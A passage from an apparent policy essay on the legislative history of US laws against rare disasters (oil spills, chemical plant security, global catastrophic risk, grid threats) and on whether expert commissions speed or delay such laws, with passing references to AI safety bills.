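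Gould and Van Loo expect later Congresses to do little, so they want laws that adjust automatically. Congress could require banks to hold more capital whenever a measure of economic growth rises, without a new vote or a regulator's decision. It could also write AI rules that take effect only if unemployment passes a set level. Such laws can become stricter if Congress does nothing, whereas a law under Romano's proposal would expire.

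Automatic triggers also partly address the case for waiting, because legislators could pass a rule now that costs companies nothing until researchers confirm the hazard. However, it is hard to find a warning sign that is measurable, difficult to manipulate and likely to appear before the disaster. Unemployment can be measured, but no similar statistic would provide warning of an engineered virus.

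Even if Congress passes too few of these laws, a particular bill may still be bad. Gould and Van Loo's argument is about legislators' incentives, so it is no reason to think that the next bill has the right threshold.

### Telling a rejection on the merits from inaction

A bill can deserve to fail and still fail for an unrelated reason. For example, a bill with an unworkable definition may die because a committee chair never opened it. Bad drafting should count as an explanation only when there is some sign that the people who stopped the bill knew about the defect and cared about it.

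The committee record is the obvious place to look.

| Evidence | Suggests a rejection on the merits | Suggests inaction or another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Witnesses on both sides discuss a specific defect | No hearing in several Congresses |
| Amendments | Opponents propose a better threshold or definition | Opponents propose nothing, or only delay |
| Stated reasons | A decision-maker names a fault that others can check | No reason, or only that the bill needs more study |
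| Response to a revised bill | Opponents who objected to the fault drop their opposition | Opponents find a new objection each time |

None of these signs is reliable alone. A chair can hold a hearing for show, or may skip one because the committee examined an almost identical bill the year before. Opponents may offer amendments meant to make a bill unworkable. Officials who stop a bill to please a donor will give a respectable reason if they have to give one. Governor Gavin Newsom, for example, published his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. Others can therefore check his objections, but publishing them does not prove that they were decisive.

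How opponents respond to a revised bill is the most useful evidence of whether their objections are sincere, because it is hard to fake. If a trade group says that a rule on dam inspections would burden small farms, the sponsors can exempt small farms. A sincere group should then soften its opposition, unless it had a second objection that it did not mention. If it fights the new version just as hard, the burden on farms was probably not its main concern.

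This test works only when someone has stated an objection. Where a bill has died in committee five times without a hearing, researchers could ask former chairs and their staff whether they had read it and what they thought was wrong with it. Researchers could also mix such bills with similar ones that became law and ask specialists who don't know the outcomes to assess them all. If the specialists found the failed bills no worse than the successful ones, defects in the bills would be a poor explanation for the different outcomes.

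## What let some laws on rare disasters pass

A bill against rare disasters may pass because a disaster has made legislators want it enough to settle the disputes blocking it, or because leaders attach it to another bill that has to pass anyway. Four cases, on oil spills, offshore drilling, chemical plants and global catastrophes, help separate the effects of these two causes.

### Oil spill bills from 1975 to 1988

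In July 1975 the Attorney General sent Congress a draft law that would make whoever spilled oil pay for the damage, up to a limit, without proof of fault. A fund paid for by the oil industry would cover the rest. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) recounts what happened next. Walter Jones sponsored the bill and chaired the House committee that kept approving it, so he knew the history well but was hardly neutral.

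| Congress | How far the bill got | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | One House committee approved it | A second House committee took no action |
| 1977–78 | The House passed it 322–59, and the Senate passed a different version | The session ended ten days after the Senate vote |
| 1979–80 | The House passed it 288–11 | Negotiators dropped it from a law on toxic waste |
| 1981–82 | One House committee approved it | It went no further, and the new Reagan administration opposed it |
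| 1983–84 | The House passed it inside a toxic waste bill | The Senate took no action |
| 1985–86 | Both chambers passed versions | They could not agree on a text |
| 1987–88 | The House passed it inside a budget bill | Negotiators dropped it |

The House passed the bill in five Congresses, so lack of support was not the main problem. Jones blames a dispute over preemption. The House wanted a single national system that would replace state liability laws and, in most versions, stop states from running their own oil spill funds. The Senate's 1986 bill would have left every state law in place. This disagreement was much like that of the imaginary senators, who nearly all want a safety rule but split over whether it should override state laws.

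Must-pass bills did not solve this problem. House members attached the oil spill provisions to larger bills five times between 1980 and 1987, but negotiators from the two chambers removed them four times and the Senate ignored the other bill. A must-pass bill saves a proposal from waiting for floor time, but the oil spill bill did not lack floor time. Only a small tax on oil to pay for the fund survived. Congress enacted it in 1986 but provided that it would start only if the rest of the law passed.

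Three large oil spills kept the subject under discussion but also failed to end the disagreement between the House and Senate about state laws. The tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Massachusetts in December 1976 and leaked about 8.5 million gallons. The *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off the French coast in 1978, and a Mexican well, Ixtoc I, leaked at least 125 million gallons from June 1979. A spill's distance from American shores may have mattered more than its size. In 1969, an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, had spilled only about 700,000 gallons, but the oil washed up on American beaches and was shown on American television, and Congress made spillers liable for cleanup costs the next year.

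### The *Exxon Valdez*

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Three months later Jones's committee approved a new version of the bill and again voted, 26 to 16, to override state liability laws. The full House reversed that decision in November, voting 279 to 143 to let states keep stricter laws. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* attributes the change to the spill and to President George H. W. Bush's interest in the environment, which seem to have weakened the oil industry's influence. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, urged Bush to veto the bill if it reached him in that form.

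The House had favoured an oil spill law for years but insisted on preemption, which the Senate would not accept. The disaster made the House willing to drop that condition, and Jones, who had argued for preemption, finally got his law without it.

Even then, the two chambers took nine more months to agree. The main new dispute was over double hulls, which have a second layer of steel that can keep oil in a tanker if the outer layer breaks. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington: Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, the Bush administration endorsed a plan to require them, while the oil and shipping industries lobbied against the expense. In June, The Texas Observer (1990) complained that the two industries had "successfully bottled up" the bill while the tanker *Mega Borg* burned off Galveston.

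Further spills probably kept up the pressure. Three tankers had accidents within 24 hours in June 1989, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas. NOAA (2015), the federal ocean agency, counts another 8 million gallons spilled along the coast over the following year. The final compromise required double hulls. Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees agree on oil spill liability measure for US* (1990) reports that it also let states impose stricter liability and run their own funds.

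The Senate passed the Oil Pollution Act by 99 votes to none on 2 August 1990, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > Senate > Vote 518*. The House passed it the next day by 360 to none, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 671*, and Bush signed it on 18 August. The law was more contested than these votes suggest. The previous November, the House had voted only 213 to 207 to remove the limits on what negligent spillers could owe. After losing such fights, few members had any reason to vote publicly against an oil spill law.

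A draft that had been through seven Congresses clearly helped, since sponsors did not have to invent a liability system in a hurry. But Jones describes the bill's one basic purpose as compensation. Most of the direct precautions, including double hulls, came after the accident and were meant to prevent another like it. The law put a navigation light at the reef that the *Exxon Valdez* had hit. It also banned tankers from the surrounding waters if they had spilled more than a million gallons since two days before the accident.

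The delay hurt people affected by spills in the meantime, but it produced a stronger law. The 1976 bill would have created a $200 million fund, worth about $460 million in 1990 prices, and overridden state laws. The 1990 act allowed the fund to spend up to $1 billion on a single spill and did not override state laws.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. The well then leaked more than 100 million gallons of oil, about ten times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled.

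The House passed a bill on drilling safety and liability by 209 votes to 193 at the end of July. In the Senate, the majority leader, Harry Reid, introduced S. 3663, which would have removed a $75 million limit on what a company owed for damages. He then postponed the vote until September. The New York Times reported that some Democrats from oil-producing states had joined Republicans in opposing the bill, and that senators also disagreed about when to lift a temporary ban on deepwater drilling. Reid's party held 59 seats, so even with all its votes he would have been one short of the 60 he needed. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress without a Senate vote.

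The calendar was probably part of the reason. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in the third month of a Congress, which left sponsors 21 months to pass a law, and they needed almost 17. The Deepwater Horizon exploded with only eight and a half months left. On the same schedule, the oil spill bill of 1989 would have lapsed in early December, just after the House had passed it and long before the chambers agreed on double hulls. Sponsors of the drilling bill could have started again in 2011, but by then Republicans controlled the House. (A presidential commission also published its recommendations that January, too late for the old Congress.)

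Congress also had less earlier work to build on in 2010. Legislators had argued about oil spill liability since 1975, but most had paid little attention to the design of deepwater wells. Many of the victims most likely to win legislators' sympathy also got money without a new law. BP and its partners paid about $67 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). If BP had relied on the $75 million liability limit, Gulf fishermen and hotel owners might have made that limit much harder for senators from oil states to defend.

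In 2012, Congress passed a law about the BP oil spill as part of a highway bill. It sent most of BP's water-pollution fines to the Gulf states for restoration and economic recovery. The law cost the industry nothing extra and gave several states money, so it had the political advantages of disaster relief.

After the spill, the Interior Department issued new safety rules within months and broke up the agency that had overseen offshore wells. But a department can loosen its own rules without Congress's approval, and in 2019 the Interior Department relaxed some of its post-spill rules.

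### How disasters change what Congress does

Political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Such an event gives people who want a new law free publicity, which partly makes up for the industry's advantage in money and access. But Birkland finds that the effects of disasters vary between policy areas, depending partly on whether an organised group of experts or campaigners is ready with proposals. This fits the contrast between 1989 and 2010 quite well.

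It is less clear that disasters change legislators' minds. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, examined House members' votes on 380 environmental questions between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen of these votes came soon after one of five events: the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Kahn compared each member's votes on those fifteen questions with the same member's other environmental votes that year.

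Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalists' side on votes linked to disasters. They were also slightly more likely to miss those votes, perhaps because some did not want to be seen opposing safety at such a time.

Kahn's explanation is that disasters encourage the most committed environmentalists to propose stricter bills. In the study, the typical sponsor of a bill linked to a disaster took the environmental side in 73% of votes, compared with 57% for the typical sponsor of an ordinary bill. Among the votes for which Kahn knew the sponsor, the fall in support almost disappeared once he controlled for the sponsor's voting record. But even then support did not rise, so there is little sign that disasters won members over in general.

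The results differed widely between events. Members were about 15 points more likely to take the environmental side after Love Canal, and 27 points less likely after Chernobyl. Kahn also compared the same members' votes on similar proposals about nuclear companies' liability in 1975 and 1987, before and after the two nuclear accidents. Twenty-five had moved against stricter liability and only five towards it.

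The study is likely to miss a disaster's effect when the disaster makes a measure so popular that hardly anyone opposes it. Its votes come from a list by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that usually leaves out nearly unanimous votes. The list omits, for example, a 350–10 vote after Three Mile Island for more money to train nuclear inspectors.

Disasters have a clearer effect on what Congress talks about. Three Mile Island came up in 52 hearings in the Congress of 1979–80 and in three in the Congress of 1987–88. Coverage of the disasters in The New York Times fell to almost nothing within three years. If attention to the AI incidents of 2026 fades as quickly, sponsors of AI safety bills have until about 2029 to use it.

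After Three Mile Island, Congress seems to have accepted some nuclear safety measures more readily than others. On 29 November 1979, eight months after the accident, the House voted 217 to 161 for an amendment that regulators should report which reactors complied with safety rules. The same day, it voted 254 to 135 against an amendment to halt new construction permits for six months, even though the halt would have affected eight plants at most.

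### Security at chemical plants

The attacks of September 2001 made people worry that terrorists could blow up a chemical plant and release a cloud of toxic gas. That autumn, Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a bill requiring high-risk plants to assess their weaknesses, improve their security and use safer chemicals or processes where feasible. The Senate's environment committee approved it 19 to 0 in July 2002.

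The American Chemistry Council, the main trade group, and its allies then campaigned against the bill. They objected mainly to letting officials influence which chemicals a plant used. Several Republicans who had supported the bill in committee turned against it, and the full Senate never voted on it. The unanimous committee vote had overstated the bill's support, because senators cast it before the industry put pressure on them. This is one of the clearer examples of an industry stopping a bill, although the objection had some merit. An engineer who replaces one dangerous chemical may have to store more of another, and a government inspector may not know which is worse.

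Four years later, with no new attack on the country, Congress acted. The trade group now supported federal rules, partly because its members had already spent money on security under a voluntary code that many of their competitors ignored. Congressional negotiators put a short provision into the yearly spending bill for the Department of Homeland Security, which President George W. Bush signed on 4 October 2006. The provision required the department to set security standards for high-risk plants. But the department could not reject a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, so it could not make a company switch to safer chemicals. The provision was due to expire after three years.

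Congress kept extending the programme, often in other spending bills, and in 2014 passed a separate law that gave it four more years. Three further extensions kept it running until 27 July 2023. By then it covered about 3,200 plants, and the trade group that had fought the 2002 bill was asking Congress to renew the programme.

The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for another two years, but only two days before the deadline. The Senate was about to leave for its summer break, so supporters needed unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, and the programme lapsed. Officials could no longer inspect the plants or require them to have a security plan, and two years later Congress had still not restored those powers.

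No large industry group blocked renewal, and the House vote suggests that 60 senators would have supported it. The Senate's rules therefore explain the lapse better than they explain most failures. But one senator can only block a shortcut. The majority leader could still have held a cloture vote after the summer. That would have taken several days of floor time, and chemical plants were apparently not a high enough priority for that in a quiet year.

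### A law on global catastrophes

In 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, proposed a bill on dangers that could set back civilisation or end it. The bill's main element was a task force of federal agencies to study how the government should prepare, according to *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, a Federation of American Scientists article in favour of the bill. The senators were their parties' leading members on the homeland security committee, which made the committee stage much easier for them than for most sponsors.

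Congress enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the defence bill for 2023, which passed the House 350 to 80 and the Senate 83 to 11 in December 2022. The votes are almost no evidence of what members thought of the act, because the bill ran to thousands of pages on military pay, weapons and much else.

According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, the law requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of six risks: artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The department must update the assessment at least every ten years. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out the first assessment, which the department published in 2024.

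By the time this law passed, Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans, though none of the catastrophes the law covers had destroyed a civilisation. The Federation's article based its case on the pandemic, comparing its estimated $16 trillion cost to the country with the $65 billion that the White House thought it would take to help prevent another. The law also gave work only to government departments and placed no duty on any company, so industries had little reason to oppose it. Pielke recommends updating the assessment every year or two instead of every ten.

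### Why small measures travel inside large bills

Measures like this one are common. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Casas, Denny and Wilkerson searched laws for the text of other bills that seemed to have failed, and called the bills they found there hitchhikers. Counting hitchhikers as successes makes Congress look more productive and less partisan, because members without much power often get their proposals enacted this way. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

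By the final vote, a senator can stop an unrelated measure in a defence bill only by opposing the whole bill, and few will vote against soldiers' pay to block a report on supervolcanoes. Opponents therefore try to keep such measures out beforehand. The leaders who put the bill together generally include an unrelated measure only if the senior members of both parties on the responsible committees accept it. A proposal with a powerful opponent may fail at that stage, out of public view, as the oil spill provisions repeatedly did in conference committees.

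Sponsors who want a measure in a must-pass bill have good reason to remove anything a powerful group would fight. That may be why the 2006 chemical provision was much weaker than the 2002 bill. Must-pass bills can also weaken safety rules, as a spending bill did in 2000 by deregulating derivatives.

### Laws that have to be renewed

The chemical provision passed partly because it was temporary, but that also allowed it to lapse. Renewal is another veto point because keeping a temporary rule requires a new law, so opponents can end the rule by delaying.

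If a rule expires every three years and has a 90% chance of renewal each time, its chance of surviving the nine renewals it needs to last thirty years is about 39%. The chemical programme lasted sixteen years through several renewals, which is fairly long for a law that has to keep being renewed.

The Oil Pollution Act combined permanent duties with a temporary tax. Its rules on liability and double hulls have stayed in force since 1990. The tax that pays for the oil spill fund expired at the end of 1994, and Congress did not bring it back until 2006. It lapsed again for all of 2019, and the IRS confirms that it expired a third time on 31 December 2025.

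A lapse is sometimes justified. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 financial year, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the interest it has earned recently exceeds what the government spends from it, so a legislator could reasonably decide that it has enough. The earlier gap is harder to justify, because in 2006 the fund held $485 million, less than half of what the law then allowed it to spend on one large spill.

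A permanent rule can also weaken without being amended. The 1990 act set the $75 million limit that Reid wanted to remove in 2010. It also required the government to raise its limits with inflation, which would have brought this one to about $125 million by then, but the limit was still $75 million.

### Writing laws that keep working

Gould and Van Loo expect later Congresses and agencies to do too little, so they advise legislators with a rare chance to pass a strong law to write one that needs as little further action as possible.

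A law can use automatic triggers so that it doesn't depend on officials choosing to act. If the 1990 act had adjusted its limits by the consumer price index each January, no official could have left them unchanged for twenty years. In 1991, Congress passed a law that restricts a bank's growth when its capital falls too low, even if its regulator would prefer to wait. Dodd-Frank was weaker. Congress wrote only that regulators "shall seek" to make banks hold more capital in good times, and the resulting rules did not adjust automatically.

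A minimum rule sets the least that an agency must do. Congress first let officials examine banks in 1863, and within a year it had to require two examinations of each bank annually. It later ordered regular inspections of offshore oil platforms, mines and risky food factories after disasters in each industry. An agency can inspect more often than the rule requires, but it isn't allowed to stop inspecting, even if it is overworked or friendly to the industry.

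Congress can also write a strict rule that takes effect if an agency misses a deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency had repeatedly missed deadlines for rules on hazardous waste, partly because companies kept suing it. Congress responded with a strict default rule and an even stricter one for a later date. Delay now hurt the companies more than it helped them, so they brought fewer lawsuits, and the agency met its deadlines.

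Finally, Gould and Van Loo want several enforcers, so that state agencies, other federal agencies or private lawsuits can act if the main regulator does not. Unlike extra veto points, extra enforcers make action more likely. If a regulator has a 50% chance of acting against a dangerous company, adding two independent enforcers with the same chance raises the probability that at least one acts to 87.5%. In practice the gain is smaller, because the same lobbying or ignorance may affect all three. The Oil Pollution Act allows for more than one enforcer by letting states impose their own liability. The federal chemical programme depended on one department, and when that department's authority ended, no other federal agency could take over the inspections.

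Much of this makes a law harder to pass. Companies can see what a default rule or an extra enforcer will cost them, and a dispute over whether states should keep their own rules blocked the oil spill bill for fourteen years. Strong defaults also make it harder to remove a bad rule, which is why Romano prefers expiry dates. Gould and Van Loo suggest delaying a rule's start date, since companies may fight less hard against costs that are years away. That would help with industry opposition, but it would give legislators even less to show voters before the next election.

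### Comparing the cases

The chemical bill of 2002 and the provision of 2006 had such different fates that they are best compared separately.

| Measure | Recent disaster | Draft ready | Industry divided | Vehicle | Duties on companies | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spills, 1990 (passed) | *Exxon Valdez* | Yes, apart from double hulls | Not clearly, but it wanted a federal law that overrode state laws | None | Strong | Duties permanent, tax lapsed three times |
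| Offshore drilling, 2010 (failed) | Deepwater Horizon | Only in part | No, mostly opposed | None | Strong | Never in force |
| Chemical plants, 2002 (failed) | Attacks of September 2001 | Yes | No, mostly opposed | None | Strong | Never in force |
| Chemical plants, 2006 (passed) | None that year | Yes | Yes, the main trade group accepted rules | Spending bill | Moderate | Lapsed in 2023 |
| Global catastrophes, 2022 (passed) | Covid-19 | Yes | Not affected | Defence bill | None | New assessment at least every ten years |

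These five cases cannot prove what causes such laws to pass. They differ in many other ways, including who was President, which party ran each chamber and how long was left before an election, so several explanations will fit equally well. They are also well known partly because their histories are dramatic. Bills on hazards that never produced a disaster or a famous campaign are missing, and they may be the most common kind.

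Even these few cases show that neither a disaster nor a must-pass bill is enough by itself. Three bills followed a disaster without a must-pass bill to carry them, and two of them failed. Negotiators removed the oil spill provisions from four must-pass bills. The two measures that did pass inside larger bills required much less of companies than the Oil Pollution Act did. A sponsor who does not want to wait for a disaster may therefore have to choose between getting a weak law passed soon and continuing to push a strong bill that keeps failing.

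## Whether commissions lead to laws or delay them

Sponsors who cannot pass a bill sometimes ask instead for a commission, a temporary expert or bipartisan body that investigates a problem and recommends action. Supporters think a commission can settle disputes that legislators cannot, while sceptics think it mostly gives legislators a respectable reason to wait.

### Political cover and delay

A good commission can establish facts that both parties accept and write text that legislators can put into a bill. It also gives legislators political cover, because those who vote for an unpopular measure can say that a respected panel recommended it. According to *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011), a commission under Alan Greenspan gave the Reagan White House and congressional Democrats enough cover to compromise in 1982, when Social Security was about to run short of money. But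 that problem had a deadline, and few rare disasters have one.

A commission can also study all of a hazard that is divided among several committees. In Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, the political scientist Jordan Tama argued for an independent inquiry into the January 2021 attack, partly because no single committee covered policing, intelligence and social media. He also acknowledged that politicians often appoint commissions to avoid blame or put off a decision.

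Research outside the United States supports the sceptics' view of politicians' motives for appointing commissions. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, which uses British data, finds that short-term blame avoidance strongly influences whether politicians appoint an inquiry after a crisis. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, which studies Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that governments use expert commissions to manage blame but hold back when handing authority to experts looks too risky.

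But a commission appointed for selfish reasons can still be useful. In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission on the faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons. *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama's book on commissions, concludes that Bush mainly wanted to defuse political pressure before the election. The commission didn't report until 2005, after he had won, yet Tama credits it with helping to bring major changes to the intelligence agencies.

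Waiting for a commission hurts a bill more if the bill had a good chance of passing without one. Suppose a bill has a 17% chance of passing in each Congress, and waiting for a commission uses up one whole Congress. Without the commission, the bill has about a 31% chance of passing within two Congresses, so the commission has to raise its chance in the second Congress from 17% to 31% just to make up for the wait. For a bill with the average 1.7% chance, the commission only has to raise it to 3.4%.

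Delay reduces a bill's chance of passing far more after a disaster than at other times. If the chance is 50% in the present Congress and 17% in the next, the combined chance is about 59%. If a commission used up the present Congress, it would have to raise the bill's chance in the next one from 17% to about 59% to make up for the delay, and by then the public may have lost interest.

### Tama's study of 51 commissions

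The main evidence that commissions work comes from *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011), which covers all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. Each had at least one private citizen as a member and could only give advice.

*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) reviews the study and describes its two measures of success. Tama checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001, scored highest at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest at 1.33.

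The most important factor was whether a commission followed a crisis. Commissions appointed after an attack or scandal usually had much more effect than those appointed in quiet times to promote a policy. Commissions also did better if they had a narrow subject, worked quickly and reached a unanimous conclusion. A narrow subject offends fewer interest groups, and working quickly lets a commission report while people still care. Commissions created by presidents tended to do better than those created by Congress, which takes longer to set them up and choose their members.

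Commissioners' political standing counted for more than their expertise. Most commissions recommend things that somebody has already proposed, and they add the agreement of respected people from both parties. For example, the idea of a single director of national intelligence dated back to at least 1971, when a report proposed it, but it gained momentum only when the 9/11 Commission endorsed it.

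More than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied were unanimous, which is surprising given how divided Congress is. He thinks former politicians find agreement easier because they no longer gain from attacking the other party, and because they spend dozens of hours together in private. Commissioners then have to persuade Congress to act on their recommendations. Harold Brown, who led a 1990s commission on intelligence, told Tama that to get anything through Congress "you need a full-court press", and admitted that his commission had not tried one.

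The scores deserve some caution. Tama based each on between two and twenty interviews, with a median of six, and some of the people he asked were rating their own work. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, complains that Brown's commission scored 2.78 while a 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08, even though the government adopted none of the latter's main proposals over the next year and a half. (Johnson worked for Brown's commission, so he is not neutral either.)

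A commission's effect is also hard to separate from that of the crisis that produced it. After an attack, Congress might have passed similar reforms without any commission. Tama's detailed case studies help with this problem, but they rely heavily on what participants believe would have happened without the commission.

The larger difficulty in applying Tama's findings to bills on rare disasters is that he studied national security commissions, which mostly tell government agencies to reorganise or spend more. He expects commissions on domestic subjects to have similar effects after a crisis, but he did not test this, and a chemical company is freer to fight a recommendation than an army general is.

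### Zegart's count of ignored advice

The political scientist Amy Zegart reached a much gloomier conclusion about some of the same years. She traced every unclassified recommendation for reforming American intelligence made between 1991 and the attacks of September 2001, and reports in *9/11* (Zegart 2007) that twelve commissions, government reviews and think-tank groups made 340 of them.

| What happened before the attacks | Recommendations | Share |
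|---|---|---|
| No action | 268 | 79% |
| Some action | 37 | 11% |
| Full implementation | 35 | 10% |

Most of the 35 only called for more study. 84% of the advice concerned four weaknesses, such as poor sharing of information, that investigators later blamed for the failure to stop the attacks, so it was not obviously bad. Zegart notes that the CIA's director had publicly ranked terrorism among the top threats every year from 1994. Her explanation in *Spying Blind* is resistance inside the agencies, the career interests of politicians and officials, and the fragmented structure of the federal government.

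Tama and Zegart disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tama asks whether the government adopted a commission's main proposals, while Zegart asks whether it carried out each one. If a commission made twenty recommendations and Congress passed a law on the three most important, Tama would count a success and Zegart would count seventeen failures. The period Zegart studied also had few crises of the kind Tama thinks commissions need.

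How often commissions appear to lead to laws also depends on the dates chosen for the count. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The press and the new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the proposal, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. Tama's two-year window is just long enough to include the law, but a count that stopped on the day of the attacks would have recorded the proposal as ignored.

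A commission appointed in a quiet year may be useful mainly for giving legislators proposals to use after a disaster. One congressional aide told Tama that the Department of Homeland Security would not exist without the Hart-Rudman Commission. Even if the aide is right, the commission's proposal did nothing to prevent the September 11 attacks.

### The 9/11 Commission and the committees of Congress

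The 9/11 Commission had five Republicans and five Democrats, none of them in office. In July 2004 it published a unanimous report with 41 recommendations, including a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed these changes at first, but the public strongly supported them. In December the House passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act by 336 to 75 and the Senate by 89 to 2, according to the Government Printing Office's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004).

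The law gave the new director less control over budgets and staff than the commission had wanted. Some members of Congress feared that the director would interfere with the military chain of command, and PBS NewsHour's *Congress Passes Sweeping Intelligence Reform* (2004) reports that negotiators settled the dispute only days before the vote. Even so, less than five months after the report, Congress passed a law that changed several powerful agencies.

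Congress was far less willing to change itself. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. It recommended that each chamber have one main oversight committee and one appropriations subcommittee for the department. It also warned that members value their committees' jurisdictions almost as much as the boundaries of their districts.

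The House set up a permanent homeland security committee, but other committees kept much of their authority. The Center for Public Integrity attributes this to pressure from powerful committee chairs. In Roll Call's *Oversight Confusion Hinders Security Policy* (2011), a spokesman for the House transportation committee defended its claim to oversee the Coast Guard and the disaster agency FEMA, and pointed out that many other departments also report to several committees.

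By 2013 the government had carried out most of the 9/11 Commission's 41 recommendations at least in part, but Congress had not consolidated its oversight of the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force's *Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2013). The task force counted more than 100 panels claiming authority over the department, compared with 36 for the Defense Department, whose budget was ten times as large. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014) lists 92 committees and subcommittees plus 27 other groups, so the task force's count probably includes some of those other groups. In the Congress of 2011–2013, the department took part in 289 hearings and more than 4,300 briefings and similar meetings.

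The task force argues that divided oversight left the country more exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is plausible but hard to measure. Both chairs of the 9/11 Commission sat on the task force, so it was not an independent check on their advice. Officials also have their own reasons to want fewer committees questioning them.

The House could have reorganised its committees by majority vote, without the Senate or the President. It had fewer veto points to get past than the intelligence law did, and the same commission, crisis and unanimous report behind it. The difference is that the people who had to approve this change were the ones who would lose power. (The dispute over a select committee on AI involves the same problem.)

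### Electromagnetic pulse and the power grid

A nuclear explosion high above the country could produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that may damage power lines, transformers and electronics over a very wide area. Congress set up an expert commission to study the danger, and the commission reported and testified at intervals between 2004 and 2017.

The GRID Act came closest of any bill to acting on this danger. Its sponsors wanted the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the national grid, to be able to order protection against several threats, including a pulse. A House committee approved the bill 47 to 0, according to Power Magazine's *New House, Senate Bills Allow FERC To Protect Grid From Threats*. LegiScan's *US HB5026* shows that the full House passed it by voice vote on 9 June 2010 and that a Senate committee agreed to report its own version on 5 August.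 The bill then stalled on the Senate calendar, and sponsors later reintroduced it without success. A related bill, the SHIELD Act of 2013, died in committee.

Some proposals did pass as part of larger bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* describes a provision in a 2015 transport law that lets the Secretary of Energy order emergency measures to protect or restore the grid. Utility Dive confirms that the provision covers electromagnetic pulses. The GRID Act would have gone further by letting the regulator order companies to fix a known weakness before any emergency if the industry's own standards did not address it.

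The Critical Infrastructure Protection Act followed a similar path. It was first introduced in 2013 and lapsed, but Mabee reports in *Threats to the Electric Grid* that Congress put the bill's language into the defence bill for 2017. Mabee, who campaigns for grid protection, complains that this provision orders more studies and plans without strengthening the grid.

Sceptics could cite the commission on electromagnetic pulses as a typical case of delay, since more than a decade of expert reports led mostly to further research. But the Congressional Research Service's *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (2022) finds that specialists still disagree about how large the risk is and whether large-scale protection of the grid is necessary or even feasible. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere also ended direct observation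 of their electromagnetic effects. The commission had a narrow subject, but there was no crisis to prompt legislation and it could not settle the facts, so further study may have been a reasonable response.

### Legislators as commissioners

Tama advises against putting serving legislators on commissions. In 2010 President Barack Obama appointed a commission on the national debt, and 12 of its 18 members were in Congress. Only 11 of the 18 supported the final plan of tax rises and spending cuts, and Congress did not enact it.

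The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to improve US defences against cyberattacks, is a strong counterexample to the view that commissions delay laws. Four of its fourteen members were serving legislators, and two of them, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, led it. In March 2020 it published its recommendations along with draft legislation. The defence bill that Congress enacted on 1 January 2021, over President Trump's veto, contained 25 of the recommendations, including the creation of a national cyber director in the White House.

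Unlike former legislators, serving ones can speak to the chairs who decide what goes into a must-pass bill, and they are still in office the next year to try again. They held only four of the fourteen seats on the cyber commission, compared with twelve of the eighteen on the fiscal commission. But the commissions also dealt with different subjects. Taxes and pensions affect nearly every voter, while few people outside Washington object to the White House gaining a cyber director.

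The proposals that passed in that bill mostly reorganised or strengthened the government. The commission also wanted to make software and hardware companies liable for damage from flaws they knew about and had not fixed, but Congress left that out. In the chemical and grid cases too, the parts that would cost companies most were the hardest to pass.

### Commissions after Deepwater Horizon and during Covid-19

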